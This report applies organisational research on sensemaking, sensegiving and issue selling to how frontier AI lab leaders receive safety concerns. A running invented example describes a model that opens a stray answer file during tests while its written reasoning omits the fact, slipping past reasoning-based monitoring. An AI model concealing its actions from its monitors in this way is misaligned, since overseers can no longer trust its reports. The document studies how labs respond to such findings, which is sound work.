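# How leaders of AI labs frame safety concerns, and how far research on sensemaking explains what happens to them

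## Sensemaking, sensegiving and the people involved in an AI lab

Sensemaking is the process by which people form a plausible account of unclear or surprising events. Sensegiving is an attempt to shift other people's understanding towards an account one prefers. Both terms come from the study of organisations, where researchers have applied them to hospital emergency rooms, university reforms and military accidents. They may also help explain what happens to safety concerns at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These labs employ researchers to look for dangerous behaviour in their own models, and some of the concerns those researchers raise change the company's plans while others have no effect.

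Leaders of an AI lab may go ahead with a release despite a safety concern because they understand the evidence differently from the people who raised it. A test result that alarms the person who ran it can look routine to the person who has to approve the release. Or the leaders may understand the evidence perfectly well but have too much at stake in the launch. Sensemaking research bears mostly on the first explanation, and how much it explains depends on what scholars mean by "sensemaking".

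### How people settle on an account

The idea took its standard form in *Sensemaking in Organizations* (1995), by Karl Weick (1936–2026), an organisational theorist at the University of Michigan. The book lists seven properties. In Weick's headings, sensemaking is grounded in identity construction, retrospective, enactive of sensible environments, social, ongoing, focused on and by extracted cues, and driven by plausibility rather than accuracy. The properties are easier to follow in roughly the order in which a person would experience them.

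Sensemaking begins with a surprise. In their review of the field, Maitlis and Christianson (2014) describe it as the work of understanding events that are new, confusing or otherwise violate expectations. Weick separated two conditions that trigger it. People facing uncertainty have no basis for an interpretation, while people facing ambiguity have several interpretations and can't choose between them. More data may not help much with ambiguity, since each new fact may fit every interpretation.

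People then look backwards, because they can only give meaning to something that has already happened. They rely heavily on memory and selective attention to do this. Weick (2020) later reduced the whole process to a loop in *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing*, from flux to hunches, words, actions and back to flux. Flux is the stream of events before anyone has named anything in it. Putting a hunch into words matters a great deal, because other people can then repeat it.

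In *Sensemaking as a Tool in Working with Complexity* (2009), the organisational consultant Merryn Rutledge describes a meeting of the steering committee of a health programme that needed a state legislature to keep funding it. The legislature's advisers had labelled the programme "disease management", which several committee members thought too narrow. Then somebody suggested "system-ness", meaning a health system in which patients work with whole teams of providers. Others used the word, dropped it and came back to it. By the end of the meeting the committee had agreed to build its lobbying strategy around it, without asking too closely whether it fitted everything the programme did. The word was plausible in Weick's sense, because it was good enough to act on.

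Rutledge drew on a revised list of features that Weick published with Sutcliffe and Obstfeld in 2005. That paper defines sensemaking as "the ongoing retrospective development of plausible images that rationalize what people are doing", a definition Weick still quoted in 2020. The word "rationalize" is uncomfortable because it means that the account people reach both explains events and justifies what they were already doing. Rutledge interviewed 21 members of two such groups. Nineteen could recall moments of sensemaking, and all 19 thought it had helped their group make progress. This is weak evidence of anything except satisfaction, because the members were judging their own progress and a group can progress confidently with a wrong account of events.

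People's identities shape how they interpret events. An engineer who takes pride in shipping reliable software and a researcher whose job is to find dangers will notice different cues in the same log file, and each will become slightly more sure of that identity as a result. Sensemaking is also social, because people test their hunches on colleagues before trusting those hunches.

The risk is that people stick with their first plausible explanation. According to a summary of Weick's book, once people have an explanation, later information that contradicts it tends to strengthen it. Taken literally, this would mean that nobody ever changes their mind. It is also hard to reconcile with another feature in Rutledge's list, that groups keep updating their accounts as new information comes in, though people plainly react in both ways. In *Karl Weick Embracing Curiosity in the Face of Uncertainty*,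 Sally Maitlis of the University of Oxford put it more mildly, telling Butcher that a first plausible story comforts people by reducing anxiety and can leave leaders less receptive to information that ought to change their view.

Weick's remedy was to act on the story while continuing to doubt it. One of Weick's favorite examples was wildland firefighters, who post lookouts and stay in communication to deal with the fire they believe they are facing. They also mark out safety zones and at least two escape routes in case they have misread it.

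Weick calls sensemaking "enactive" because people's actions change the situation they are trying to understand, so an interpretation can produce the evidence that supports it. He borrowed an example from intensive care. Doctors predict that an extremely premature infant will almost certainly die, they and the family withdraw life support because of that prediction, and the infant dies. The doctors may well have been right, but the death doesn't confirm their prediction. Similarly, a lab that considers a model safe and stops testing it will collect few signs of danger.

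The frame therefore matters more than the decision. A frame is a way of describing an issue that makes some facts and responses seem relevant and others not. In April 1994 two American F-15 pilots shot down two friendly helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people. Scott Snook, whose analysis Weick quotes at length, argued that we should ask what the pilots thought they were looking at rather than why they "decided" to fire. He came to see the case as one of "good people struggling to make sense". That is a humane way to start an inquiry, but an investigator who starts there will tend to find honest misunderstanding even when somebody understood the danger and went ahead.

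Researchers also disagree about where sensemaking starts. Sandberg and Tsoukas (2020), in *Sensemaking Reconsidered*, object that researchers have focused on interruptions and neglected the sense people make while absorbed in ordinary work. They describe operators feeding a ball mill, a type of grinding machine, in a nickel plant. While the mill runs well, the operators respond to it without deliberating. A small hitch makes them pay attention, and a lasting one makes them step back and analyse the machine. If that fails too, outside engineers examine the mill in the ways customary in their own trade. Sandberg and Tsoukas treat these as four different types of sensemaking. If they are right, many odd results at an AI lab never become anybody's concern, because someone who sees a strange output reruns the job out of habit, gets a normal one and moves on.

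### The university president

*Sensemaking and sensegiving in strategic change initiation* (Gioia and Chittipeddi, 1991) set the terms for research on sensegiving. This ethnographic study followed the first year of a strategic change at a large public university under a new president, and divided the year into four phases.

In the first phase, envisioning, the president forms an idea of what the university might become, which is sensemaking. In the second, signaling, the president presents the idea to other people and tries to get them to see the university that way too, which is sensegiving. Re-visioning is a return to sensemaking, as the president rethinks the idea in light of how people respond. Energizing is a second round of sensegiving, this time to get people to act on the revised idea. Gioia and Chittipeddi found that the last two phases repeat, so the leader keeps alternating between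 sensemaking and sensegiving. Kraft, Sparr and Peus (2015), in *The Critical Role of Moderators in Leader Sensegiving*, stress that the way employees understand a change also affects what the leader thinks and says about it.

A study of one university over one year can show that such a cycle exists, but not how often sensegiving works or on whom. The bigger limit for this report is that Gioia and Chittipeddi watched a leader promoting a change. None of their four phases involves a junior employee warning the president of a danger. The textbook *Strategy as Practice* (2007) reprints the paper, and its editors' introduction calls the focus on top management "quite traditional". Later work has mostly kept that focus. Kraft and colleagues searched for research on organisational change that dealt with sensemaking or sensegiving and found over 500 articles. They limited their review to leaders'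 influence on employees because most of the literature is about that. A 2021 chapter, *Upside-Down Organizational Change*, instead covers change that begins at the bottom, and predicts that it will differ in kind from top-down change.

A president can call meetings, send newsletters and restructure departments, all of which Kraft and colleagues list as means of sensegiving, while a safety researcher with a warning may be able to do little more than write a memo. A president can also benefit from being vague. *Visionary Ambiguity and Strategic Change* (Social Science Space, 2012) reports Gioia, Nag and Corley's argument that ambiguous vision statements help to get strategic change started. Vagueness is unlikely to help a warning in the same way, because staff can read their own hopes into a vague vision, but a manager with a deadline will probably read a vague warning as a small problem.

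Almost any talk at work influences somebody, so sensegiving needs to be distinguished from other kinds of influence. Suppose a model has failed a safety test. A researcher who only posts the scores in a shared channel is giving information. A head of product who tells the team to ship on Thursday regardless is giving an order, which works whatever the team privately thinks. If the safety team agrees to sign off in return for two more weeks of testing after launch, the two sides have bargained, and neither has changed its view of the failure. A manager who tells the board that the model passed is deceiving them. Sensegiving would be the manager telling the team, accurately, that every earlier model failed this test too, and that this is the sort of minor flaw the company fixes after release.

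The boundary between sensegiving and deception is the least clear. By definition, people need only prefer the account they promote, not believe it, and every account leaves something out. When Gioia and three colleagues studied a university task force in *Symbolism and Strategic Change in Academia* (1994), they found that its symbols revealed some aspects of the change and concealed others, which helped members get round resistance. Gioia and colleagues also had trouble telling sensemaking and influence apart. A workable rule is that choosing among true facts counts as sensegiving until the speaker knows that the listener will come away believing something false. Outsiders will often be unable to tell when a speaker knows this. Schildt and colleagues class sensegiving as an exercise of power, along with sensebreaking, the attempt to invalidate others' existing understanding.

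### Who can see what, and who can decide

Five groups of people matter most when a concern comes up at a frontier lab, and they don't look at the same evidence.

Safety researchers directly see test transcripts, logs and sometimes the internal workings of the model. They can make recommendations but can seldom delay a release by themselves. Executives can delay a release and move staff and computing power between projects, but they mostly see the researchers' work in summary, next to revenue figures and news of rivals' upcoming launches. The board can replace the chief executive, which is the largest power anyone inside the company has, but it meets occasionally and depends heavily on what executives choose to bring it.

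Outside evaluators, organisations that test models independently, see whichever version the lab gives them, for as long as the lab allows. Their power depends on what they report and whether they may publish it. Like the visiting engineers at the nickel plant, they can notice what the regular operators have stopped noticing, but they can also miss what any operator would know. Regulators work mainly from documents that companies are legally required to produce. Their powers to act on these documents vary by country, from asking questions to imposing fines or going to court.

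So the people with the fullest view of the evidence tend to have the least authority over the release. Those who do have authority rely on summaries, and someone has to choose how to word them. Maitlis, in conversation with Butcher, recalled Weick's observation that people notice what they have the concepts, roles and capabilities to act on. If a company has no procedure for responding to a faint warning sign, its leaders may not recognize the sign even when they read a memo about it.

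### How far a concern gets

Uptake means how far a concern gets, and it has four steps: people with the power to respond hear the concern, believe it, answer it with reasons, and act on it. "They ignored the warning" can describe a failure at any of these steps.

A concern can skip a step and still reach a later one. An executive may act without believing, for example by paying for extra tests of a danger she considers imaginary because a regulator is bound to ask about it. Everyone in a meeting may also believe a concern without anyone replying to it. It therefore makes sense to look for separate evidence at each step, since a calendar entry can show that a meeting took place but not that it persuaded anyone.

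Dismissing a concern means setting it aside without weighing it on its merits. A company that instead rejects a concern for stated reasons may be behaving exactly as it should, since researchers raise false alarms too. Outsiders can't tell which happened from the schedule, because the release date stays the same either way. A better test is whether the person who raised the concern could say afterwards what evidence would have changed the answer. A reasoned rejection gives her something to argue with, whereas after a dismissal she may have been told only that she worries too much or that the team is very busy, or been told nothing. The distinction doesn't depend on who later turns out to be right, since a manager can dismiss a mistaken concern, or weigh a sound one carefully and still reach the wrong answer.

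### One report and five readings of it

In an invented example, a lab tests a new model on 300 programming problems. The model writes out its reasoning before each answer, and the lab relies on this reasoning to monitor its models. The testers have accidentally left a file of answers on the same machine. The activity log shows that the model opened the file in 12 of the 300 runs, but its written reasoning in those runs sets out a solution from scratch and never mentions the file. A safety researcher writes this up under the title "Model hides its reasoning" and posts it nine days before the planned release.

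The title is already an act of sensegiving. "Hides" implies a purpose. "Omits" would have matched the log just as well.

The engineer who maintains the testing software suspects a bug. The software has cut off long outputs before, so it may have lost the sentences about the file, and the engineer thinks an afternoon's work should settle it. The colleague who designed the test blames the test, because customers don't leave answer keys where the model can find them, and the instructions asked for a clean solution, which the model produced. A product manager remembers that the previous model's notes didn't always match its behaviour either, links to the old ticket and calls it a known issue. The head of monitoring is more worried. The release plan assumes that staff will catch misbehaviour by reading the notes, so if the notes leave out the important part in 4 percent of runs, somebody should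 spend three weeks finding out how general the problem is before the model is released. A second safety researcher wants to stop altogether, arguing that further tests would rely on the same notes and so couldn't clear the model.

All five are looking at the same log, and nobody is lying. They differ in which cue they picked out and which response then seems natural. Some of their readings are also easier to disprove than others. The bug theory is the easiest, since the engineer can open the untrimmed output and see whether the missing sentences are there. "Known issue" is much harder to disprove, partly because it is true that earlier notes failed to match. But the old ticket doesn't show whether those earlier gaps included anything that mattered for monitoring, and the reassurance of having a ticket number makes people less likely to check.

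If the team accepts the test designer's interpretation, it will delete the answer file and run everything again. The rerun will show no mismatches, because a model with no file to open has nothing to leave out of its notes, but the matter will look closed. The team will have acted on its interpretation and produced a result that seems to confirm it, which is a small example of what Weick calls enactment.

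Suppose the head of research replies "Known issue, thanks" and closes the thread. The concern has been heard but has gone no further. If she didn't check whether the new issue was the same as the old one, she dismissed the concern. She could instead have replied that she had compared the two sets of logs and that the earlier mismatches also involved files the model shouldn't have opened. She could have added that a separate monitor reading the activity log flagged all 12 cases, and that she would reconsider if it missed any. That would be a reasoned rejection, even though the model would ship on the same day in both cases.

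We can't tell from the reply alone why she chose that reading. She may have thought of the old ticket because it was familiar, as Weick would expect, or because every other reading threatened a launch nine days away. One way to find out would be to send her the same report with the release six months away and see whether she asked for the logs. Real companies almost never provide such a pair of cases. The nearest substitute is a record of what people checked before they answered and what they stood to lose if the answer was different.

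## When leaders and staff try to shape how others see an issue

In the invented example, the head of research answered a warning in three words. She could also have said nothing, or called a meeting and argued for her interpretation until the others accepted it. *Triggers and Enablers of Sensegiving in Organizations* (Maitlis and Lawrence, 2007) uses fieldwork in three British symphony orchestras to investigate why people try to shape their colleagues' understanding of some issues but not others.

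Orchestral musicians are specialists with long training who care a great deal about the quality of their work, and the people who set their budget generally can't do what they do. A safety team at a frontier lab is in a similar position, except that the lab's executives may be former researchers themselves.

### What prompts people to speak

The researchers followed the orchestras for over two years, conducted 120 interviews and watched 107 meetings. In each orchestra they chose nine issue domains (areas where questions keep coming up), which gave them 27 cases to compare. For each case they worked out whether leaders had engaged in sensegiving, and whether stakeholders (the musicians and others with an interest in how the orchestra was run) had done so. Then they looked for conditions that were present where a group had engaged in sensegiving and absent where it hadn't.

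The study is useful because it includes cases where people kept quiet. A study of persuaders alone can describe what they do but not how they differ from people who kept quiet.

Maitlis and Lawrence distinguish triggers, which give people a reason to try to shape how others see an issue, from enablers, which make it possible. Stakeholders tried when the issue seemed important and the leaders seemed incompetent to deal with it. They were able to do so when they had expertise on the issue, legitimacy (other people accepting their right to speak about it) and an opportunity to speak.

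Suppose an orchestra's first horn has started to miss notes, but the management wants to renew her contract. The other players care because they have to play alongside her, and they doubt that a general manager who came from marketing can hear the problem. They know about horn playing, everyone accepts that players may judge other players, and their committee meets the manager every month. They will probably speak up. They would probably say nothing about which firm should print the concert programmes, even if they thought the manager was bad at choosing printers.

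Leaders instead stepped in when an issue was ambiguous and when it involved many stakeholders who disagreed with one another. Expertise also helped them do this, as did the orchestra's good performance in that area. A manager whose tours make money, for example, may be more willing to talk about touring than one whose tours have lost money.

According to Maitlis and Lawrence, leaders and staff both try to shape how others see an issue when they see or expect a gap in how the organisation is making sense of it. Staff do this when they think a leader can't cope with the issue, and leaders do it when they think a large group of people can't agree about it.

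The finding about incompetence needs some care, because the musicians' low opinion of the management may have followed their fights with it, or at least grown with them. A musician who had fought the management over an issue had good reason to tell an interviewer that it was incompetent on that issue, unlike one who had let the issue pass. Weick's idea that people make sense of things in retrospect would lead us to expect this. Performance raises a similar problem, since a leader who explains a policy well may get better results from it. Two years of watching meetings helps to establish what came first, but 27 cases from three organisations are too few to settle such questions, or to show whether a group with plenty of expertise can manage without legitimacy.

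### When both sides push, or neither does

In an earlier paper on the same orchestras, *The social processes of organizational sensemaking*, Maitlis (2005) sorted the cases by how much sensegiving the leaders did and how much the stakeholders did. Rating each group high or low gives four patterns, each of which tends to produce a particular kind of account and a particular kind of action. The descriptions below follow van Egmond (2024), *Making sense of organizational change*, a master's thesis on change in a public organisation.

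| Pattern | Leaders' sensegiving | Stakeholders' sensegiving | Typical account | Typical action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | High | High | One shared account, rich in detail | A continuing series of consistent actions |
| Fragmented | Low | High | Several accounts, each less clear and detailed | Actions that don't fit together |
| Restricted | High | Low | One shared account, short on detail | Usually a one-off action |
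| Minimal | Low | Low | No shared account | A one-off action, if any |

Roughly, stakeholders, who know the work, supply the detail, and leaders combine what they hear into a unified account. The TheorizeIt wiki entry *Theory of Organizational Sensemaking* likewise links the outcome to how much information there is and how much control top management exerts.

Any of the four patterns could have followed when the model opened an answer file in 12 of 300 test runs. If the head of research had stayed out of the discussion, the lab's actions would have been fragmented. The engineer would have patched the testing software, the test designer would have deleted the answer file, and the head of monitoring would have started a three-week study of a test that the other two were changing. If the head of research had announced "known issue" before anyone else posted, and nobody had objected, the lab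 would have had one account containing almost nothing from the log, and it would have taken one action, closing the ticket. In the minimal pattern, everybody would have assumed that somebody else was handling the issue.

The guided version would have required her to spend several days going back and forth between the five of them. They might have agreed that the software was fine, that the notes did leave things out, and that a monitor reading the activity log should cover the gap. Each of them could then have acted on this without asking her again.

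Larsen writes in *What Does It Mean?*, a summary for managers of Maitlis's research, that leaders who guide people in this way typically meet them one at a time. They listen to each person, give their own views and steer towards a consensus with people who aren't in the room. When something urgent and confusing happens, though, leaders are tempted to call one big meeting. Maitlis expects this to go badly, because everyone is interpreting the problem at once and the leader can't work on each person separately. The result is closer to the fragmented pattern. A lab with an alarming test result and a launch date would very likely hold such a meeting.

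Meeting people one at a time is also risky. A safety researcher who meets the chief executive alone hears the product team's views only from the chief executive. Two researchers with the same worry may each leave believing that nobody else shares it. The resulting account could be wrong even if it is detailed and widely shared.

Consistent action is also a more natural goal for an orchestra, whose players must all follow the same tempo, than for people looking for an unknown danger. They may do better to consider several incompatible accounts for a while. The guided pattern is therefore not always the best one. Larsen recommends the fragmented pattern when an organisation needs wide experimentation to produce alternatives, and the restricted pattern when it needs quick, decisive action.

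### Predictions for a safety team

To apply these findings to a lab, we can treat the executives who can stop a release as the leaders, and the safety team, board, investors and outside evaluators as stakeholders. The safety team has expertise almost by definition, but it may lack legitimacy on the questions it cares about most, or be left out of the meetings where executives decide them.

If the orchestra findings carry over, safety researchers will press executives hardest about dangers they think the executives understand poorly, and say less about equally serious dangers they trust the executives to understand. Someone could test this inside a lab by asking researchers to rate how serious each danger is and how well executives understand it, then counting the memos and meeting requests about each one. The prediction would be false if researchers pressed just as hard about the dangers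 they trusted executives to understand.

This would be a problem for technically skilled executives. Staff may assume that a chief executive who once published papers on training methods has already thought of a concern, and so not raise it. Her expertise would then leave her hearing little except her own account, which is the restricted pattern.

Staff may also speak up because they distrust the executives' motives, regardless of how competent they think the executives are. If such distrust turns out to cause most attempts at persuasion in labs, Maitlis and Lawrence identified the wrong trigger for this setting. Better explanations wouldn't remove that distrust.

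The finding about opportunity is easier to test. If a safety team loses its regular place at release meetings while its staff and workload stay the same, it should try to persuade executives less often. If its attempts hold steady or increase, access to meetings isn't what limits sensegiving at that lab. A fair count would have to include private messages, shared documents and appeals to people outside the company, since the team may have moved its efforts elsewhere. Access to meetings may matter less in a company where anyone can post to a channel that everybody reads than it does in an orchestra.

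A team's legitimacy tends to be limited to certain questions. Colleagues may accept that the safety team is entitled to report what a model did in a test but think it should have no say in the launch date. A team in that position can be expected to report results freely but seldom argue about the date, while a team whose approval the company requires can be expected to argue about both. The prediction is wrong if the two teams argue about dates equally often. If it is right, someone else has to draw the conclusion "we should wait" from a result like "12 of 300 runs", and that person may not want to. Separate research on issue selling covers how to get people higher up to pay attention.

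Executives can be expected to explain most on ambiguous issues that divide many groups, such as whether to let the public download a model, and least on narrow technical concerns raised by a single team. Long, careful explanations of a clear-cut problem that only the safety team had noticed would be evidence against this prediction. If the prediction is right, a researcher who gets no reply can't infer that the executives disagree with her. They may have felt no need to explain because too few people were arguing about her concern, and she might get an answer sooner if she got the legal department interested in it.

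The finding that good results in a domain enable leaders to speak about it implies that executives should talk less to their staff about safety after a visible safety failure. But a failure also makes matters more ambiguous and brings in new stakeholders who disagree, and both of these trigger leaders to speak. The theory can therefore explain either outcome, so it doesn't predict whether executives will talk more or less. To test it, we would need two issues that are equally disputed among the same groups, where the lab has a good record on one and a poor record on the other. If the finding holds, executives should say more about the issue with the good record.

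The two orchestra papers also suggest when a lab will fragment. Poor performance in a domain discourages leaders from speaking about it, and it probably makes them look incompetent, which gives staff a reason to speak. So if executives say little in the weeks after a safety failure, the lab should have several rival accounts of what went wrong and several remedies that interfere with each other. A consistent series of remedies would count against Maitlis's scheme, unless the executives had ordered it, because the scheme's four patterns don't cover orders.

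The guided pattern seems the least likely to hold in an AI lab. In this pattern, executives and the safety team both push hard for their views of an issue and end up with one detailed account. But they could also push for incompatible accounts and become more attached to them over time. If they argued for months and finished further apart than they began, extensive sensegiving on both sides would not have been enough to produce a shared account.

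### Where a lab stops resembling an orchestra

Maitlis and Lawrence leave open how far their findings apply to other organisations, and frontier labs are a hard case. Everyone in the hall can hear when an orchestra plays badly, and there will be another concert soon, so people can form a fair idea of whether the management is any good. They have much less evidence of how well a lab manages the risk of catastrophe, a danger that orchestras don't pose and that might appear only once, and late. A lab that has never had a catastrophe may have excellent safeguards, or it may not yet have built a model capable of causing one. Its executives could point to the same clean record in either case and feel equally entitled to talk about safety.

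Secrecy affects who the stakeholders are. Everyone in the orchestra has heard the horn player's missed notes, but at a lab perhaps six people know about a test result, and confidentiality rules may stop them from discussing it with anyone else. They have fewer occasions to speak, and the executives have less to explain because the people who might have disagreed don't know about the result. The orchestra findings suggest that secrecy would quieten both groups and push the lab towards the minimal pattern. Nobody tested this in an orchestra, but a researcher with access to a lab could compare concerns that were widely known there with similar ones that only a few people knew about.

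Labs also race each other, whereas orchestras compete for audiences and grants but gain no lasting lead by being first to perform a piece. Guiding people towards a shared account takes time, and executives who believe that a rival is about to launch will say they don't have it. Larsen's advice about quick, decisive action gives them a respectable reason to announce their own account and move on.

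A lab's head of safety is also hard to place in the scheme. She leads her own team but is a stakeholder when she talks to the chief executive, and she may tell them different things. Classifying her as a leader or a stakeholder could change which of the four patterns a case belongs to. Kraft and colleagues found three papers on sensegiving by middle managers but left the subject out of their model because they focused on the factors mentioned most often in the literature.

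### Whether the audience changes its mind

Maitlis and Lawrence explain who tries to persuade others, not who succeeds. Maitlis's earlier paper comes closer to explaining success, because it looks at the accounts and actions that came out of each case. But we can know that a group reached a shared account without knowing whose account it was, and critics complain that research of this kind neglects power. On uptake, the two papers offer the most evidence about whether people raise a concern and what the organisation eventually does, and much less about whether anyone in between believed the concern or answered it.

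*Sensegiving and the Role of Cognitive Shifts In the Work of Leadership*, by Foldy, Goldman and Ospina, offers one possible way to judge whether these attempts work. It proposes looking for a cognitive shift, which is a change in how an audience understands an important element of the organisation's work. The shift may concern the issue itself or the people the organisation exists to serve or mobilise. A lab could check for one by asking the head of product what she thinks the log shows before she reads the safety report, and again afterwards. Without the earlier answer, we might credit the report with persuading someone who already agreed with it.

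Kraft and colleagues drew on 26 papers for their model of what helps or hinders leaders' sensegiving. Two of the factors directly concern the audience, its emotions and whether the message fits its schemas, the stored knowledge people use to interpret events. In familiar situations people apply their schemas with little effort. When something doesn't fit, they have to adapt old schemas or build new ones, which takes attention. Leaders seem to know this. Kraft and colleagues cite a study by Bisel and Barge of a healthcare organisation with a budget deficit, where leaders had to reconcile their message about the planned change with employees' existing beliefs about the organisation, including that it couldn't close the deficit.

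If the model also applies when staff try to influence leaders, executives should accept a warning more readily when it resembles a problem they already know how to handle. They should then be more receptive to a report titled "Gap in the monitoring plan" than to one titled "Model hides its reasoning", and a lab could test this by sending the same report to different managers under the two titles. But if the behaviour really is new, a description that makes it sound familiar may obscure what the researcher wanted to report. Kraft and colleagues also don't measure how much any of these factors changes people's minds, and how often a literature mentions a factor is a poor guide to how much it matters.

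Van Egmond describes two studies that cover what happened to the audience in more detail. In one, Balogun and Johnson followed a company through a restructuring in which staff couldn't work out who should do what in the new divisions. Tensions grew, and people tried to carry on as before. They had made sense of the situation well enough to keep working, but not in the way the restructuring required.

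In the other study, Pedersen (2019) observed a healthcare organisation where a leader used an inspiring story to win the team over to a new way of working. Once the team had adopted it, staff ran into unforeseen consequences and told much gloomier stories about them, which prompted leaders and staff to deal with the problems together. Van Egmond counts the staff's storytelling as sensegiving, and it appears to have worked. But the staff were describing things that had already gone wrong, which their leader could go and see. A safety researcher usually has to convince executives while a log is still the only thing they can look at.

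## How staff raise a concern and what makes managers listen

Before a safety researcher posts an odd log, she has to decide what to call it, who should see it first, and whether to send it today or wait until she knows more. Organisational researchers study these choices under the name "issue selling", which means staff's efforts to get their superiors to pay attention to an issue. Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford set out the idea in 1993. Top managers can't attend to everything, so the people below them have some influence over what the company treats as important. Related research looks at voice, which means speaking up at work with a concern or suggestion, usually to someone with more power. Voice researchers have looked closely at how the listener reacts, which the orchestra studies mostly left open.

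### Words, allies and timing

Dutton, Ashford and two other researchers studied issue selling at a nonprofit hospital and published the results in 2001. They asked 42 mid-level managers to describe times when they had tried to draw top managers' attention to an issue, including failed attempts. The issues included outdated practices, budgets and patient safety. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*, the moves the managers made to sell these issues concerned packaging, involvement and process.

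Packaging is how the seller presents the issue, for instance by making a business case for it or tying it to a goal the organisation already has. In the invented example of the model that opened an answer file, the researcher could tie her finding to the release plan, which relies on the model's notes for monitoring. Involvement means bringing in colleagues and superiors. The researcher might ask the head of monitoring to sign the report with her, so that it doesn't look like one person's worry.

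Process covers the choice of channel, the preparation and the timing. She needs to have the engineer rule out a bug first, or the whole thread will be about whether there is one. But the release is nine days away, and acting on the report becomes more disruptive with each day she spends making it harder to dismiss.

The hospital study is a good record of what people try, but much weaker evidence of what works, because all the accounts came from one hospital and from the sellers' own memories. A manager who got her budget will recall how well she prepared, even if she got it because her boss had money left over.

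Many people with a concern never reach the stage of deciding how to present it, because staff judge their chances before they speak. In an earlier study, Dutton, Ashford and colleagues asked middle managers what made a setting favourable for selling an issue. The most common answers were top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture. A survey by Milliken and colleagues, which Tourish and Robson cite in *Sensemaking and the distortion of critical upward communication in organisations*, found that 85 percent of respondents had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses. Over a long career, a single such experience is easy to have, so the figure shows that many people have kept silent at some point but not how many concerns go unraised.

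### Money or morals

Someone raising a social or ethical issue can argue that acting on it is good for the company or that it is right. *Crafting social issues at work* (Sonenshein, 2006) tested which argument people choose. MBA students each picked a social issue they cared about and wrote down their private reasons for caring. Half then read about a company that embraced social responsibility, and half about one that rejected it. Finally, they wrote a memo trying to persuade a boss, peer or subordinate at that company.

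*From the Bottom Line of Our Hearts* (Conner, 2007) reports that students' memos contained more economic reasons and fewer appeals to values such as fairness than their private statements did. Sonenshein calls this shift "issue crafting". It was larger when the students wrote to a boss or to an unsympathetic company. A Rice Business article on his research adds that the gap between what employees believe and what they say in public shrinks as they gain power.

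Sonenshein concluded that people can bring about change even in inhospitable places by speaking to their audience's concerns. But his experiment shows only what MBA students expect a boss to find persuasive, because no real boss received the memos.

Thirteen years later Sonenshein helped to test whether they were right, and found that they mostly were not. *The money or the morals?* (Mayer, Ashford and colleagues, 2019) reports three field surveys and an experiment with written scenarios. In these studies, moral language was more influential than economic language, especially when the speaker linked it to the organisation's own values or mission.

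Rice Business' *How To Get Company Buy In For Your Cause* describes two of the surveys. In one, 141 working adults recalled raising a social issue with a superior. In the other, which had 176 participants, employees reported how much moral and business language they had used, and the managers they were trying to convince reported how successful the pitch had been. The second design is better because the employees didn't rate their own success. Moral arguments worked less well when the issue didn't fit the company's goals. For example, managers at a water utility will more readily back a clean-water campaign than managers at a paper mill will.

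Mayer and colleagues also looked at why moral language worked. Managers appear to have gone along because they expected to feel guilty if they refused, not because the language inspired them to do good.

If this carries over to AI, a frontier lab is more like the water utility than the paper mill. OpenAI (2026), for example, introduces its policy on raising concerns by calling rigorous debate essential to making AI safe and beneficial. A safety researcher who turns her worry into a forecast of lost revenue may be giving up her best argument. But the causes in the surveys included charitable giving, disaster relief, and race and gender at work, and a manager can support a disaster appeal without missing a launch date. None of these studies measured how much guilt it takes for a manager to delay a product by three weeks. Both sides of an argument at a lab can also quote the mission, because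 it promises benefits as well as safety.

### What objecting costs

The content of a message affects how managers see the person who brings it. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) distinguishes challenging voice, which aims to change accepted policies or practices, from supportive voice, which defends them. The Institute for Public Relations summarises Burris's three studies in *Topic: Upward Communication*.

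The first study used data from managers and their supervisors in 281 restaurants. People who spoke up more to challenge how things were done got worse performance ratings, and those who spoke up more in support got better ones. That could be because weak performers complain more, so Burris also ran an experiment. He had 45 business students and working professionals play a manager and read about an employee who either challenged a policy or supported it. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer, and were less likely to take up the challenger's ideas. In the third study, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how to supply a new music department in a small chain of bookshops, and the people who challenged again got lower ratings and less support for their suggestions.

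The finding about ideas is weaker evidence of prejudice than it looks. We would expect even an unprejudiced manager to refuse challenges more often than proposals to carry on as before, because accepting a challenge means doing extra work and perhaps admitting a mistake. The loyalty ratings are harder to excuse. A person can object to a plan out of loyalty to the company, but the readers in the experiment tended not to see it that way.

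A warning shortly before a release is almost by definition challenging voice. Titling it "Gap in the monitoring plan" might soften the challenge, since the researcher would then be defending a plan that everyone has already agreed to. Adding a third version of the employee's message to Burris's design would be a fairly easy way to test whether managers penalise this disguised challenge less.

Being close to a manager doesn't seem to make employees more likely to raise concerns, or the manager more receptive to them. The University of Notre Dame reports on a study of prohibitive voice, which means expressing a worry about risk or objecting to how things are done. The researchers expected closeness to have both effects, but "Neither was true," says Hurst, one of the researchers. Perhaps people with a good relationship have more to lose by spoiling it. So a lab executive who gets on well with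 the safety team can't take its silence as a good sign.

A manager's self-confidence matters too. Fast, Burris and Bartel (2014) studied managers who doubted they could meet the expectations of their role. In a field study, these managers asked for input less often than others, and their staff spoke up less. In an experiment, participants who were made to feel less capable as managers sought less input, were harsher in judging an employee who spoke up and were less willing to use the employee's suggestion. Defensiveness about their egos accounted for the effect.

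Maitlis and Lawrence found that musicians spoke up when they thought their leaders were incompetent. If the leaders privately agreed, their self-doubt would have made them least willing to listen just when the musicians were most eager to talk. But leaders don't always share their staff's doubts about them. An executive who is incompetent and doesn't know it may happily ask for everyone's opinion. I worry more about an executive who suspects she no longer follows the technical work, which could describe many capable people as models become more complicated.

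### What is left by the time it reaches the top

Tourish and Robson's theoretical article on critical upward communication describes a loop that lets little criticism reach managers. Agreeing with managers is safe and often rewarded, so managers hear a lot of agreement. Disagreeing is risky, so staff do it mildly or keep quiet.

Managers react strongly even to mild criticism, because people notice negative information about themselves more than positive information, and because organisations under threat tend to fall back on familiar routines. Staff see the reaction and say less. Managers then hear little criticism, come to believe that nearly everyone shares their views, and take this apparent agreement as proof that the views are right. They see the next critic as an obstacle to overcome or as someone who doesn't have the company's interests at heart.

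This loop can continue without anyone lying or even noticing it. Tourish and Robson think that managers mostly don't know they are discouraging criticism. In earlier fieldwork for *Critical upward feedback in organisations* (2003), they found such managers in a health care organisation, where they surveyed 146 staff, interviewed 15 in detail and ran six focus groups. Informal feedback to senior managers was mostly absent and, where it existed, too positive. The senior managers overestimated how much feedback they got and were unwilling to consider that it might be distorted.

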